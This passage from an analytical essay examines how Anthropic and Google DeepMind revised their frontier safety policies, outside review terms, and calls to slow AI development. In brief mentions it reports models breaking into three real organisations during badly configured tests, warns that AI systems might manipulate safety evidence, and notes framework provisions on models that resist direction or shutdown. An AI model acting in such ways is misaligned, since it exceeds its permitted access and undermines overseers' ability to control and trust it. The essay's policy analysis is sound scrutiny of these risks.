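None of these requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under the tougher recommendations for the whole industry, developers would need a strong argument that neither the best state-backed hackers nor any employee, including the chief executive, could steal and misuse a model, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. The recommendations also include a warning that AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence, and might have manipulated it. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone.

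The outside review requirement could matter most. The policy requires reviewers who have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it lets them see an almost complete report and publish anything except confidential information. Those terms are better than some METR has worked under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, though it redacted nothing. But the exception for confidential information is broad and would probably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment.

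Anthropic's case in that section of the August report also depends on continuity between models. Anthropic argues that current models have no severe hidden misalignment partly because earlier ones had none. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic has not withdrawn the continuity premise, but it acknowledges that the premise could fail.

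As of mid-November, Anthropic had said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of crossing the threshold and would publish more. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may also update the policy again to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

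### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By then Amodei had called for slower development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

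Several things had happened shortly before. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) presents the essay as a response to Coxon. Amodei himself stressed that AI had been improving much faster since the summer. All of these probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

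The essay did not change Anthropic's obligations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the company's first filing that it would host evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to help build better AI, and that the company told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Amodei went further on 19 November, the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares. He said that the company "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe. This time he did not make the commitment conditional on other companies. By the end of the month Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's statement comes close to restoring the promise the company dropped in February, but a chief executive's statement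 is easier to go back on than a written policy backed by a board.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's April 2025 agenda came between two versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model approaches them. The February 2025 version said that whether the company adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy already had its footnote about rivals by then, and OpenAI added its own clause about them in April.

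Google DeepMind's September 2025 update added a threshold for harmful manipulation, almost the opposite of OpenAI's decision on persuasion five months earlier. It also expanded the discussion of models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down, and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. The company attributed the update to continued research and discussions with experts, so the specific reason for each change is not known.

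Neither version withdraws any of the agenda's five premises. The framework depends on tests that give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, which work only if capabilities rise without large jumps. The thresholds for AI research fit the premise that progress may accelerate. So do the reviews of internal deployments, since the models that speed up a lab's research will often be unreleased. According to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (Kahn, 2026), the company published a plan in June 2026 to limit the harm its own AI agents could do if alignment fails, and it hopes to add this plan to the framework.

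Google DeepMind had less reason than the others to revise its premises, because it had phrased them cautiously. It called powerful AI by 2030 plausible and chose methods it could put in place at any time. Faster progress in 2026 made that preparation more urgent without contradicting anything in the agenda.

### Whether thresholds loosened as they came near

Critics have accused Anthropic of relaxing its rules just as they were about to apply. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made this charge in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level, including its early-warning tests, by the time it reached the third. It had not published those tests when it released Opus 4.

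An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic also pointed out that its policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. In the March 2025 entry of the policy's changelog, Anthropic recorded its decision not to keep the commitment, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch, it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It said that the threats this standard addressed did not justify such protection.

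A year later, Anthropic also revised its threshold for biological weapons. The threshold it added in March 2025 was for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. On 26 May 2026 it revised the then-current version, so that a model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists, allowing a well-funded team to develop a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one. Two weeks later, in the documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold as worded in 2025.

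The labs reply that early thresholds were badly specified, and some clearly were. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own, at a skill level the company later judged not dangerous enough to need them. The policy also specified tests in advance, and these became outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic began testing every six months instead of every three, because staff had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of good ones. The longer interval is harder to defend now that new models set records about every eleven weeks, although the policy also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

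The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. If the early thresholds had only been vague, corrections should have made some of them easier to cross and others harder. A company that wants to avoid its own rules would change them just before they applied, but so would an honest one, because people usually discover that a definition is unclear when they first have to use it.

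A few changes did make the rules stricter. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic added thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes. Its acceleration threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, which Anthropic used to declare the threshold met before it believed any released model had met it. Anthropic did this nine days before its shares began trading, so it probably wasn't determined to keep changing the threshold to avoid meeting it.

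But crossing a threshold now has milder consequences. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before it could continue training or deploying models past this point. Under the current one, it has to pursue a list of projects and report on them. Anthropic's declaration was therefore honest, but it committed the company to fairly little. Bad definitions can't justify this change, because the promise to pause was clear. Anthropic gave it up because it expected competitors not to pause. The critics are right to treat that as a real loosening, even if they accept Anthropic's reasoning about competition.

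All three labs now make some of their commitments depend on what the others do. A lab that wanted to relax a safeguard could probably find a careless rival to cite as its reason. The same clauses could instead help keep safeguards in place if every lab could verify that the others were being careful. This is one reason Amodei's proposals start with outside evaluators.

### How a slowdown would change the trends

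If the labs do slow down deliberately, trends in benchmark scores and time horizons will become harder to interpret. The delays so far are too short to show in those trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a six-week delay lowers the score on a given date by 1.7 points, which is less than the error in a typical score. If METR's time horizon doubles every 110 days, the same delay shortens it by 23%. A delay of a year would be obvious on either measure.

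An observer could easily mistake a long, deliberate delay for the exhaustion of the current paradigm. Toby Ord's prediction of appreciable slowing from 2027 could come true because labs chose to slow down, in which case we would not learn whether his reasons were right. If no powerful AI exists by 2028, Anthropic could blame its own caution. To judge such claims, outsiders would need to know how long each lab had held back and which work it had stopped.

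If the labs keep training models at the usual speed but release them later, public indexes will flatten while capabilities inside the companies keep rising. GPT-6.1 Astra is an early case, since OpenAI built the model but the public record has no score for it. METR found the same kind of gap at Anthropic before anyone had slowed down on purpose.

Amodei's description suggests that pacing may not mean returning to the old speed. On television, he compared recent progress to a car that can do 200 miles an hour when it used to do 60, and said that Anthropic might choose to drive at 90. Taken literally, the company would still be moving one and a half times as fast as before. The analogy illustrates how a lab could slow down considerably and still stay above its historical trend, though it isn't a plan.

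Slowing down could make later progress less smooth. In 2023, Altman worried that a sudden advance could exploit a stock of chips all at once. If the labs keep buying chips while they hold back training, the first large run after a pause could use far more computation than the last one before it. The jump in capability might be no larger than the inputs would predict, so Google DeepMind's continuity premise would still hold. OpenAI's premise would be harder to defend, because people would have to adapt to several steps of progress at once.
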